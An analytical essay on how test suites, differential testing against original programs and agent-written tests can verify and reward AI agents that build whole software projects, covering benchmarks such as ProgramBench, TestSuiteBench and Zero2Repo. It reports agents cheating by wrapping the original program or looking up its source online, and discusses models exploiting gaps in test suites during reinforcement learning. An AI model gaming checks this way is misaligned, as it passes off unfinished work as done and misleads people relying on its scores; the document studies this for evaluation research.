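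The fitted specification also makes some of the design decisions, so the agent practises implementing someone else's design more than creating its own. *Repo0* (2026) points out that NL2Repo-Bench gives the agent the original architecture and a detailed description of its modules. *NL2Repo-Bench* describes its tasks as having no scaffolding or signatures, but its instructions to annotators require every function's signature and a complete file layout.

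This changes what we can conclude from inherited tests about the Qwen Team's argument, which started from specifications that leave the internal design mostly open. NL2Repo-Bench makes its tests usable by specifying much of that design in advance. DeNovoSWE leaves more of it open by omitting internal functions that don't affect visible behaviour, but the agent must still match every interface that the tests call.

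### When a correct project still fails

Ding and colleagues object to inherited tests because developers write them to maintain one particular codebase. The tests may call private helper functions or depend on the structure of the original code. If one of the database's tests calls an internal function named `_split_where`, a new version that returns the right rows for every query still fails unless it has a function with that name, which even a long specification may omit.

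For their own benchmark, Ding and colleagues had software engineers and a language model write new tests for 186 projects in 11 programming languages. The tests use only public interfaces, and the engineers then wrote each specification to match the tests. Agents attempted the tasks, and a reviewing model checked whether each failure was caused by the code or the task, so that a repair agent could correct the faulty tasks.

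Claude Opus 5 passed every test for 67.7% of the projects in E2E-SWE, compared with 22.1% on NL2Repo-Bench. This is despite the original projects in E2E-SWE being larger, with a median of 7,360 lines compared with 1,500 to 4,000 in NL2Repo-Bench, and models writing more code for them. Ding and colleagues suggest that vague requirements and overly strict tests may make many NL2Repo-Bench tasks effectively impossible.

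That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The team reports no audit of the individual failures on NL2Repo-Bench. Inherited suites can also be long. The median is 79 tests in DeNovoSWE, compared with 38 in E2E-SWE, and a longer suite gives an agent more chances to fail a test and miss a perfect score.

An experiment in *NL2Repo-Bench* helps show how much missing requirements can lower an agent's score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see all the tests while it worked, its average score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Some of that gain came from learning requirements that were missing or hard to find in the specification, and the rest came from running the tests and fixing ordinary bugs. Missing requirements therefore lowered this agent's score by at most about 19 points. It still failed about 40% of the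 tests after seeing every name they use, and most of those failures were presumably due to its own mistakes.

On average, Claude Opus 5 passes 75.3% of the tests without seeing them, so at most a quarter can be impossible to pass from the specification, unless the model remembers the original project.

Both sides may therefore be right. If one test in every suite of 100 calls a private helper, 99% of the tests are fair, but no library can pass them all. An all-or-nothing reward would be useless because every attempt would score 0. A reward based on the share of tests passed would work almost as well as before, since the impossible test would lower every attempt's score by the same amount.

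Tests do more harm when passing them depends on luck. If four of eight attempts happen to name a function `read_file`, as the tests require, and the other four name it `load_file`, the first four earn a higher reward for a choice that has nothing to do with quality. RepoFactory and DeNovoSWE both check their specifications for missing names, which should prevent many of these cases, but neither check guarantees that the specification describes every behaviour correctly.

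### Does the model remember the original?

Language models train on huge amounts of public code, which may include the projects that an agent has to rebuild. The model may therefore remember the original code even after it is deleted from the machine. *PolyCodeEval* acknowledges that it can't rule this out, even though it withholds the original code and writes new task descriptions.

Choosing recent projects only partly avoids memorisation. *BenchChecker* (2026) looked for signs of memorisation in 580 repositories created after the stated training cut-offs of three older models. It flagged 68 to 82 repositories, depending on the model. About 29 would be flagged by chance at the threshold it used, so chance probably explains some of these, but not all. New repositories can contain older code, which a model may have seen elsewhere.

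Ding and colleagues directly measured copying in whole projects. They divided each generated program into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and calculated what share of those sequences also appeared in the original. For Claude Fable 5, the share was above 50% in 30 of the 186 projects and reached 98% in one. It was above 50% in 25 projects for Claude Opus 5 and in 24 for Claude Opus 4.8. For eight of the 13 models, the share was never above 50%.

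Surprisingly, the models didn't succeed much more often on the projects they had copied, so remembering most of a program evidently doesn't guarantee getting all of it right. Claude Opus 5's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on its 25 high-overlap projects than on the others, a difference of only two or three projects. The gap was 5.3 points for Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 did very slightly worse on its high-overlap projects.

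This is only partly reassuring for inherited tests, because the tests in E2E-SWE were new. A public project's original tests are also public, so a model may have memorized what they check as well as the code that passes them. Such memorization could account for part of the high NL2Repo-Bench scores. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 had the most high-overlap projects in E2E-SWE, and they also completed the most libraries on NL2Repo-Bench. But Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more libraries than Claude Sonnet 5, which had high overlap in only two E2E-SWE projects.

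Memorized code could also weaken the training data. If a strong model recites the original database from memory, its attempt passes the tests, and a smaller model then learns to imitate code that the strong model didn't work out from the specification. DeNovoSWE's filters block downloads, but they can't stop a model from reciting code it remembers. RepoFactory screens its trajectories for contamination, but its paper doesn't measure how much of their code matches the originals.

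Memorization is a much weaker explanation for the improvements from training. Before RepoFactory's fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored 23.8% on NL2Repo-Bench with whatever it already remembered about the benchmark's libraries from pretraining. The pipeline also excluded repositories from established benchmarks. Fine-tuning might have made the model better at recalling the libraries, but learning to build projects is the simpler explanation for most of the 22.6-point rise.

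### What training by imitation can show

DeNovoSWE and RepoFactory both use rejection sampling fine-tuning. Neither team used the tests as a reward for reinforcement learning.

The smaller model's gains therefore depend on the skill of the strong model it imitates as well as on the tests. RepoFactory's strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, scores 55.9% on NL2Repo-Bench, and the model that imitated it scores 46.4%. To check whether imitating a strong model was enough, *From Repositories to Training Environments* also collected Qwen3.8-Max's trajectories on six existing datasets of software engineering tasks, and fine-tuned the smaller model separately on 11,000 trajectories from each dataset. The smaller model then scored between 22.6% and 25.2%, about where it had started, so it clearly learned something from the whole-project tasks that it didn't learn from the others.

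That comparison still doesn't show how much the tests contributed. The smaller model might have learned nearly as much from all of the teacher's whole-project attempts, good and bad, but neither team reports trying this. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that raising a fixed cut-off from 60% of tests passed to 95% slightly lowered the NL2Repo-Bench score, from 26.4% to 25.0%.

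Imitation also gives a model fewer chances to exploit flawed tests than reinforcement learning does. The smaller model never receives a reward for finding a gap in a test suite, and can learn to exploit one only if the teacher did so in an attempt that passed the filters. In reinforcement learning, the model would make new attempts and earn a reward whenever it exploited such a gap. These experiments show that a repository's existing tests can help select useful examples of whole-project work, but not whether the same tests would be reliable as rewards in reinforcement learning.

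## Can a working copy of the original program serve as the judge?

An inherited test that calls `_split_where` fails any rebuilt database without a function of that name. A verifier can avoid this problem by running the original and the agent's version on the same input and comparing the results, without relying on the program's internal code. This method is known as differential testing. The original supplies the right answer to each test, so nobody has to work it out.

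Suppose the original SQL database is a program called `db` that takes a data file and a query. The file has a `staff` table with two people in sales and one in legal. A test runs this command:

`db company.data "SELECT dept, COUNT(*) FROM staff GROUP BY dept HAVING COUNT(*) > 1"`

The original prints `sales|2` and exits with code 0. The agent's version passes if it does the same. The agent can write it in C or Python, use any number of files, and choose any function names.

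The new program's external behavior still has to match the original's. A version that prints `sales, 2` fails, and so does one that takes the query before the file name. But an agent with a copy of the original can discover these details by running it.

### ProgramBench: 200 programs to rebuild

ProgramBench works this way. Its 200 programs range from small command-line tools to SQLite (a widely used SQL database), the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code. The agent gets the documentation and a compiled copy of the program, which it can run but not read, so it can't decompile it. It has no internet access and never sees the tests.

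A different agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the tests. It does have the source code, and it works as follows:

1. It explores the program, the documentation and any existing tests, and keeps the existing tests that check only outside behaviour.
2. It runs the program on varied inputs and turns the results into assertions, the conditions that must hold for a test to pass.
3. It measures which lines of the program the tests reach, and writes more tests for the lines they miss.
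4. A linter, a tool that scans code for known bad patterns, flags weak tests, such as those that check only the exit code. The agent revises these, along with any tests that fail on the original.
5. The pipeline discards tests that still don't pass consistently on the original, and tests that pass on a dummy program.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared these tests with the developers' own on 100 of the projects. On average, the agent's tests reached 79.7% of the lines, and the developers' tests 56.8%. On 12 projects where developers had written tests for the whole running program, the developers' tests reached slightly more, 66.1% against 62.2%. The linter improved the quality of the agent's tests considerably, cutting the average share of a program's tests that passed on a dummy from 18.5% to 3.7%.

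When ProgramBench was released in May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had completely solved one task at two reasoning settings. One solution was in C and the other in Python, so very different implementations can pass the tests.

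Complete solutions still seem to be rare. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) appears to give that model 7.00% on ProgramBench, third among 66 models. That would be 14 of the 200 programs, presumably those solved or nearly solved, since weaker models already pass about half of the tests on average. Scores for the earlier Claude Fable 5 need more caution. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that its fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%, which means that Anthropic's safeguards blocked requests or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

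Giving the agent the original program also lets it cheat by submitting a thin wrapper that runs the original. Yang, Lieret and colleagues looked for this when they repeated the test with internet access. Judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of the four models, but mainly because the agents had looked up the source code. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that blocking internet access doesn't stop all cheating.

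### RepoZero: the same output in another language

ProgramBench uses well-known open-source programs, so a model may have memorized their code. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to write in a different programming language from the original, which is meant to make memorized code less useful. The benchmark has 400 tasks from Python to JavaScript and 200 from C or C++ to Rust.

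Each task starts from a short program that makes 1 to 20 calls to an existing library. The agent sees this program and four sample inputs with their outputs. It must rewrite the program, along with the library code it depends on, using no outside packages. This is narrower than rebuilding a whole library, because the agent can ignore any function the short program doesn't use.

A language model proposes 60 test inputs for each program, and the team runs each one 20 times on the original. They discard inputs that cause an error or give varying output, such as those that make the program print the time or a memory address. About 40 inputs per task remain. The agent succeeds only if its version prints exactly the same text as the original on all of them.

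Exact matching makes the verifier strict. Python prints the decimal number one as `1.0`, while JavaScript prints `1`, so a JavaScript version with correct arithmetic fails unless the agent also imitates Python's formatting. Removing every input that causes an error makes the verifier more lenient, because much of the program's handling of bad input is then unchecked.

The best model at release, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 54.7% of the Python tasks and 47.6% of the C and C++ tasks. About 40% of the agents' programs ran without trouble but gave the wrong output. A verifier that checked only whether a program builds and runs would have accepted them.

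Zhang and colleagues also used the original program to help agents while they worked. A testing agent invented inputs and ran the original to get the right answers, and the coding agent then fixed any mismatches. With DeepSeek V3.1 and a basic agent program, two rounds of this raised the success rate on the Python tasks from 26.1% to 42.9%. With a better agent program, it rose from 43.8% to 52.1%. Some of the gain may come from having more time to revise, because no comparison group got the extra rounds without the original's answers.

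It isn't clear how much changing the language keeps models from relying on code they remember. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried the same rule on ProgramBench, scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2 points for all three GPT models. A model that remembers a program in C may be able to translate it into Rust.

### ProgramGym: turning the benchmark into training data

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) built training tasks in the ProgramBench format. It started with 30,459 GitHub repositories in C, C++, Go and Rust and ended with 1,648 environments, about 5% of the total. Many of the other repositories didn't build on Linux, needed a display or took more than an hour to compile. Others were never processed because doing so would have used too many tokens (about 83 million on average for each finished environment), so the 5% understates the share of repositories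 the method could handle.

Most of the programs are small. The team rates complexity with the formula that RepoFactory uses for scope, and 1,492 of the 1,648 programs score below 2. Our SQL database, which has 4,200 lines and four packages, scored 2.32 and would be among the 156 largest. Yang, Bao and colleagues say they kept most programs small on purpose, because tasks far beyond a model's ability produce almost no successful attempts to learn from.

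To write the tests, one agent divides the program into modules and a separate agent takes each module. After every round, the pipeline reports which parts of the program the tests still miss and which tests have failed any of four checks:

- The test must pass on the original program.
- It must give the same result when run twice in separate folders.
- It must fail on a dummy program that produces no meaningful output.
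- It must assert enough. A linter with 37 rules flags problems such as a condition that is always true.

Suppose a test runs the query about departments but checks only that the exit code is 0. The original program passes it every time, so the first two checks find nothing wrong. A dummy program that exits normally also passes, which reveals the flaw, and the linter flags tests of this kind too. The agent then has to add an assertion that the output is `sales|2`.

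Agents wrote 665,512 tests, about 404 per program, covering 73% of the code on average. The Qwen Team thought people couldn't write suites of this size at scale.

But a dummy program is very easy to reject. None of the four checks involves a program that is nearly right, like the database whose grouping code fails after a join. A suite could pass all four checks and still give that database a perfect score.

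DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted the training tasks, and the team selected its attempts by the share of tests they passed. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on the selected attempts raised the average share of ProgramBench tests it passed from 34.87% to 42.84%. However, the number of programs for which it passed at least 95% of the tests fell from seven to three, and it no longer solved the one program it had fully solved before. These counts are too small to show that the model got worse at finishing programs, but they show that the higher average came from programs that were still far from complete.

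The original program was more useful for reviewing code than as a source of training data. Yang, Bao and colleagues designed a workflow called Program-Agent, in which an analyst studies the original, an implementer writes the code without access to the original, and the analyst then compares the two programs and lists the differences to fix. With up to five rounds of implementation, the workflow raised the score of the Qwen model without fine-tuning by about 21 points, to 55.71%. The fine-tuned model scored 56.25% with the same workflow, only about half a point higher.

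Extra work explains some of the improvement, but the fine-tuned model scored 43.49% with a single round, about the same as in an ordinary session. Most of its gain therefore came from the later rounds, when it could work from the list of differences. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained only 1.3 points from the workflow.

### MindForge: training without the tests

In *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) had already trained a model on this kind of task without using tests to judge the attempts. They had GLM-5.2 rebuild 562 programs from their documentation and a compiled copy. An attempt counted as a success if the agent declared itself finished and its code compiled. Of the 1,001 attempts that met this standard, 973 were short enough for training. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on these raised its ProgramBench average from 37.98% to 49.51%.

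Yang, Bao and colleagues rightly object that the method can treat incorrect programs as successful examples. The RepoZero results show how often a program can run and still be wrong. Chen, Chang and colleagues say they left out a test filter because there was no clear threshold for success. This is a real difficulty, since GLM-5.2 passes only 64.6% of the tests on ProgramBench on average, and requiring a perfect score would have left almost no examples.

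Yet MindForge's model gained 11.5 points and ProgramGym's gained 8.0. This shows that a model can learn a lot from a strong teacher's unfiltered attempts, but not that filtering is harmful, because the two teams used different base models, teachers and agent programs. Measuring what the tests add would require training the same model on the same teacher's attempts with and without the filter, which neither team reports doing. Yang, Bao and colleagues say they couldn't make a direct comparison because the MindForge team hadn't released its environments or trajectories, although the MindForge paper says it releases them.

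Neither team used comparison with the original program as a reward for reinforcement learning. As with inherited tests, the evidence covers only training by imitation.

MindForge offers some evidence that practice at copying a working program helps more with copying other programs than with building from a written specification. On RepoZero's Rust tasks, which supply a program to copy, its model's score rose from 47% to 78%, well above the best score at that benchmark's release. On NL2Repo-Bench, where the agent has a long document and no program to run, the score rose only from 18.9% to 23.5%.

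### When the original is wrong, or missing

This method requires an existing program to compare against, so software that nobody has built yet needs another source of right answers. The original also has to run in a sealed container and give the same output each time, which excludes programs that depend on a live web service or a graphics card.

Comparison also turns the original's mistakes into requirements. In standard SQL, the average of an empty column is a missing value. If the original database prints 0 instead, the test requires 0, and an agent that follows the standard loses reward. Accidental choices also become requirements, such as the order of rows when a query doesn't specify one. A repeatability check won't remove such a test if the original always uses the same order.

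Whether this is an error depends on the task. In ProgramBench, the agent has to reproduce the original, bugs included, and can run any command to see what happens. Yang, Lieret and colleagues looked for output that depends on the original's implementation details, such as how it rounds decimals. They found five programs where such output might plausibly arise, but no tests that relied on it. If the agent gets only a specification, as in NL2Repo-Bench, it has no way to discover the bug, and the test produces a false negative.

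Even when the agent can run the original program, it may miss some of the program's behaviour. Chen, Chang and colleagues found that their trained model's experiments reached 58% of the original. The hidden tests may check behaviour in the rest of the program that the agent never observed.

### How much can 400 comparisons prove?

Suppose a rebuilt database answers 1% of users' queries incorrectly. If we pick 400 of those queries at random, the chance that it answers all of them correctly is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, so we would almost certainly notice the problem. If it gets only one query in a thousand wrong, the chance of missing the problem is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. Carefully chosen tests should do better than random ones, but no finite number of tests can show that two programs always agree.

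The original does make it easy to add tests later. This weakens the last step of the Qwen Team's argument, that tests created before the code can't anticipate its particular corner cases. A tester can read the agent's code, notice that it has room for only 1,024 groups, try a query that produces 2,000, and run the same query on the original to get the right answer. ProgramBench, RepoZero and ProgramGym don't score programs this way, because they fix their tests before the agent starts. The reviewer in Program-Agent can test this way, but its findings go into the next round of work, not into a reward.

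Matching output is also weak evidence of how well the agent wrote the program. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, Yang, Lieret and colleagues found a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the originals. About 60% of these solutions put all the code in one to three files, while the median original had 15. Shorter code isn't necessarily worse, but a single huge file is usually harder to maintain than the same code split across several, and the tests give both the same score.

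Speed and memory use don't affect the ProgramBench score either, as long as the program finishes in time. A tester could compare these by measuring both programs on the same queries. Security is harder to compare, because a database that lets a malformed file overwrite its memory can still match the original on every well-formed file, and the original may have the same vulnerability.

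## Can agents write adequate tests for software that does not exist yet?

Suppose someone wants a SQL database with features that no existing database offers. The Qwen Team's argument is strongest here, because there are no existing tests to reuse and no original program to run. An agent could write the tests from the specification, but the result depends on how good those tests are, so we need a way to grade a test suite.

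### Grading a test suite

A good test suite accepts correct programs and rejects incorrect ones. The first property is easy to check by running the tests on a correct program, if one is available. The share of tests that pass is the suite's validity.

For the second part, researchers create a mutant by breaking one requirement in the correct program. The test suite catches the mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants caught. This is much more demanding than ProgramGym's check with a dummy program, because a mutant does everything right except for one thing.

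Take the `staff` table again, now with two people in sales, one in legal and one with no department. We make three mutants of a correct database:

- Mutant A drops people without a department when it groups rows.
- Mutant B treats "more than" in a `HAVING` clause as "at least".
- Mutant C includes missing values in `COUNT(dept)`, although standard SQL skips them.

An agent then writes three tests:

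| Test | Expected answer | Correct database | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments with more than one person | sales, 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Number of people in sales | 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `SELECT COUNT(dept) FROM staff` | 4 | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The right answer to the third query is 3, so that test rejects the correct database and accepts only the one with the same mistake. The suite's validity is two out of three. We must discard the invalid test before computing the mutation score, because otherwise a suite of tests that always fail would catch every mutant. The two remaining tests catch only B, for a mutation score of one out of three. A test that queries the headcount of every department would also catch A.

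### 165 applications, tested from the specification alone

*TestSuiteBench*, published in October 2026, applies this method to 165 of the 200 ProgramBench programs. The agent gets a specification and has to write a complete test suite without seeing the program or its source code.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the specifications from ProgramBench's existing tests, which serve as the reference suite. Agents then wrote trial programs and tests from each draft, and another agent determined whether the specification caused each failure. The team repeated this until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the trial test failures. The median specification has 5,635 words.

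The team made the mutants as follows:

1. Link each section of the specification to the reference tests that check it, and choose six of those tests.
2. For each chosen test, have an agent change the program so that it breaks the requirement and fails that test, ideally without failing any other.
3. Keep the best three mutants for each section, and have an agent refine any that still fail unrelated tests.
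4. Discard a mutant if the chosen test doesn't catch it, or if more than 20% of the other tests do.

The refinement raised the share of mutants caught by exactly one reference test from 32.4% to 73.0%. The final set has 12,130 mutants, 135 of them for SQLite.

A mutant like this can be unfairly narrow. In one trial, an agent broke a program only for the three domain names that appeared in the chosen test, so a test with other names would have missed the fault. The team therefore told the agents to change the program's general logic. The replacement mutant dropped every domain after the first, whatever the names were.

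| Model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own programs | Cost per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

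Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from low to its highest increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost.

### What the tests missed

The suites usually tested the main features but left out combinations and edge cases. One of the programs, ast-grep, searches source code for patterns, and its specification lets users search several files at once. Opus's suite tested a search of two files and caught a mutant that ignored the second file, while Sol's tested a search of only one and missed it.

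Another ast-grep mutant ignored JavaScript `await` expressions, but only when the user gave no file path. Opus tested `await` in Python, and it tested other JavaScript patterns in named files, but it never tested JavaScript `await` without a file path. The need to cover such combinations also raised the number of tests in our SQL example from 96 to 448.

Some tests ran the right command but checked too little of the result. When a mutant produced a script for the wrong shell, Opus's test still passed because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned the program's commands.

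Suite size explains part of the difference between models. Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain. But Opus wrote only 9% fewer than the reference and still missed 44.5% of the mutants, so a large suite can test the wrong things.

Uncertainty about the right answers explains very little of why Sol's tests miss bugs. When the team let Sol run the original program to look up answers, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely moved, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Its tests still left out many of the inputs needed to expose the bugs.

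But the quality of the tests depends heavily on how detailed the specification is. On 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, Sol's tests caught 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the benchmark's specifications and only 4.0% when it worked from the documentation. For software that doesn't exist yet, somebody would have to write specifications as detailed as the benchmark's without a finished program's tests to work from.

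### Can agents build software that they cannot verify?

In *TestSuiteBench*, Opus's programs pass 91.8% of the reference tests, while its test suites catch only 55.5% of the mutants. These percentages aren't on the same scale, because a program gets credit for every ordinary behaviour it gets right, whereas the team designed the mutants so that almost every test would miss them. The gap is therefore weaker support than it seems for the paper's conclusion that agents "can build software they cannot verify."

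A better comparison is with a random half of the reference tests. Any mutant that only one reference test catches would have an even chance of escaping. These make up 73% of the mutants, so half of the tests would catch between 50% and 64% of all mutants. Opus's suites are therefore about as strong as half of the reference suite.

An agent with access to the source code wrote most of the tests in the reference suites, so the suites aren't a human standard. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many mutants a human tester would catch from the specification alone. Its results show that current agents leave large gaps when they write tests from the specification alone, but not that they can't verify software.

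A suite with such gaps could still be useful as a reward, because it would nearly always fail a poor program, even though it would often pass one with a single fault left. Suppose the suite has a 55% chance of catching any one fault. A program with one fault would pass 45% of the time, but if the chances are independent, a program with five would pass only 0.45⁵, or about 2%, of the time.

That calculation may be too optimistic, because an agent that omits a requirement from its tests might also omit it from the program. The team ran the agents' tests on the reference programs and the mutants, but doesn't report running them on programs that agents had built. Doing so would provide much better evidence of the tests' value for training.

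Agents also write invalid tests, which reject correct code. At 96.1% validity, a suite of 600 tests would contain about 23 of them. The benchmark removes them by running the suite on the original program, but new software has no original. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), a study of tests for much smaller programs, 28 of 100 invalid tests required behaviour that was not in the specification, and another 15 were based on a misunderstanding of the logic it described.

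### Zero2Repo: models write the tests and people inspect them

*Zero2Repo* gives an idea of how much work it takes to get a suite good enough for a pass-or-fail verdict on the whole project. Each of its 17 tasks has three main parts:

- a requirements document, which describes normal behaviour, edge cases and errors for each feature;
- an interface contract, which fixes the commands, function names, arguments and error types that the tests will use;
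- a hidden suite of acceptance tests, about 340 per task on average.

One task is to build a parser for TOML, a format for configuration files. The requirements document specifies that users can supply their own function for converting decimal numbers, and that this must not affect whole numbers. The contract gives the exact call, `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`. A hidden test supplies Python's exact decimal type and checks that `0.1` comes back without the usual rounding error.

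Language models drafted all three parts from existing open-source projects and rewrote the projects' own tests so they no longer depended on private functions. The expected answers come from fixed values, standard libraries or other programs, never from the code under test.

Each suite then had to accept an adapted copy of the original project and reject versions with deliberate faults or forbidden shortcuts. In each round of checking, a strong agent also attempted the task, and the specification, the tests and the run were reviewed for problems. Ten of the first 11 tasks needed more than one round. One task's specification had a rule about status codes that no test enforced.

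After that, a person spent one to two hours inspecting each task. At that rate, inspecting as many tasks as RepoFactory has would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or roughly five to ten years of full-time work for one person. That is far less than the 174 years we estimated for writing RepoFactory's tests by hand, and a large AI company could easily afford the inspection.

GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's Codex agent program, has the best result so far, with 15 of the 17 tasks solved. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 using OpenCode, and the two weakest of the 18 combinations of model and agent program solved one each. Of the 121 completed submissions that failed, 95 still passed at least 90% of the tests.

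At least one agent passed every hidden test on 16 of the tasks. This is good evidence that an agent can work out everything those tests require from the documents, although the models may have memorized some of the better-known projects. On the remaining task, a navigation filter in C, the best attempt passed 316 of 320 tests. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the other four are unfair or just hard.

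There is less evidence about what the suites miss. The team doesn't report a mutation score, so we don't know how many faults other than the ones it planted would go undetected.

*Zero2Repo* also started every task from a finished project, which could settle any doubt about the right behaviour. Its one to two hours of human work per task is therefore an optimistic estimate for software that does not exist yet.

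### Does writing more tests help?

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried model-written tests on small Python exercises. For each exercise, one model wrote 200 solutions and another wrote up to 100 tests, and the researchers chose the solution that passed the most tests. Adding tests generally improved the choice, especially on harder problems. When Llama3-8B wrote the solutions and a model trained to write tests supplied the tests, the chosen solution was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 53.6% for a solution picked at random.

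The combined tests still made many mistakes. A single test from the trained model accepted 11.2% of wrong solutions and rejected 38.6% of correct ones. Together, 100 tests accepted 16.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 22.7% of correct ones. J, the acceptance rate for correct solutions minus the rate for wrong ones, rose only from 0.50 to 0.61.

If every test erred independently at the single-test rates, a wrong solution would pass about 11 of the 100 tests and a correct one about 61, so a cut-off of 35 would separate nearly all the correct solutions from the wrong ones. The actual error rates were higher, which suggests that many of the tests were wrong about the same solutions.

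Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, give a formula for the number of tests, M, that such a vote needs:

M = 2 ln[N(1 − q) / (1 − q′)] / [(1 + c)p − 1]²

N is the number of solutions to choose from, q is the share that are correct, and q′ is how often we want the chosen one to be correct. The average branch coverage is c, and p is the chance that a test's expected answer is right. In one of the paper's examples, with 100 solutions and 96% coverage, raising the success rate from 82.6% to 87.1% takes about 71 tests if p is 0.7 but only about 30 if p is 0.8. The derivation assumes that the tests are independent, which is false when they share a mistake.

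### Why shared misunderstandings don't average out

Suppose nine models each write a test for `COUNT(dept)`, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly including missing values in the expected count. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the errors occur because one in five specifications describes the rule badly, and all the models then make the same error, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, even with 900 models.

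In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write a program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

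Voting still reduced the number of wrong results, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. The remaining errors were ones that the programs shared.

Test suites for whole projects seem to overlap in a similar way. *TestSuiteBench* combined the suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Together they caught 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone. If the three had missed mutants independently, about 18% would have escaped all of them, whereas 41% did. These misses are mostly shared omissions rather than shared misreadings. Better-aimed tests could fix them, but asking more models to test the same specification evidently won't fix many.

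In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created shared misunderstandings by adding a misleading sentence to short programming tasks. They had the model write 64 solutions to each task and selected one using the model's own tests. For the largest Qwen model they tried, on one set of tasks, the selected solution was correct 72.0% of the time with the misleading sentence and 85.8% without it. With the sentence, 84.0% of the groups of 64 still contained a correct solution, but the tests were much less likely to include inputs that would expose the mistake.

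Adding more tests of the same kind recovered little of this loss. Removing the sentence from the test writer's instructions, without changing the solutions, made wrong choices less common. So the test writer's instructions can matter more than the number of tests it writes.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, reached a similar conclusion with small Python functions. Tests written with the full specification found 27 of 30 bugs when the specification was a plain paragraph and all 30 when it was a list of rules. A test writer that planned its tests by category, without the specification, found only two. Even combined, eight suites written without the specification found far fewer bugs than the tests written with it. However, the model that wrote the code had seen only a short summary, so the test writer with the full specification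 had information that the coding model lacked. In whole-project generation, the code writer and test writer normally work from the same document, so the test writer doesn't have this advantage.

An evaluator agent that writes its own tests while grading has the same problem if it reads the same specification. A different model or a person might interpret the specification differently, which is useful because a disagreement points to a possible mistake. If the new database returns 3 for `COUNT(dept)` and a test expects 4, someone can settle it by answering one question about the specification's meaning. *Consistency Meets Verification* automates part of this by discarding tests that conflict with independently generated code. But if 4 is wrong and the code returns it too, the test passes and the mistake earns full reward.

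## How do hundreds of test results become one reward?

Running a test suite gives a list of passes and failures, but training needs a single number. Two rules are common. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the share of tests that pass, so 150 passes out of 200 give a reward of 0.75. The choice matters more for whole projects than for bug fixes, because few attempts at a whole project pass every test.

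### Four databases under both rules

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the SQL database, and a suite of 200 tests scores each one. A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each reward, as in the earlier bug-fix example, and then divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is the push that training gives the attempt:

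advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Attempt | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +0.91 |
| B | 190 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.95 | +0.78 |
| C | 120 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.00 | −1.60 |

The all-or-nothing rule gives B, which is nearly finished, the same reward as D, which passes no tests. The pass-rate rule gives B a higher reward than D, but it rewards B almost as much as the complete database.

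Without attempt A, every all-or-nothing reward would be 0, so every advantage would also be 0 and the model would learn nothing. The pass-rate rule would still rank the other three attempts.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny difference in reward count as much as a large one. If three attempts pass 190 tests and a fourth passes 191, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, as large as A's for a perfect database. If the extra test only checks an arbitrary function name, a lucky guess counts as much as finishing the project. A related algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing, so the lucky attempt's advantage is only 0.005.

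### How often does every attempt fail?

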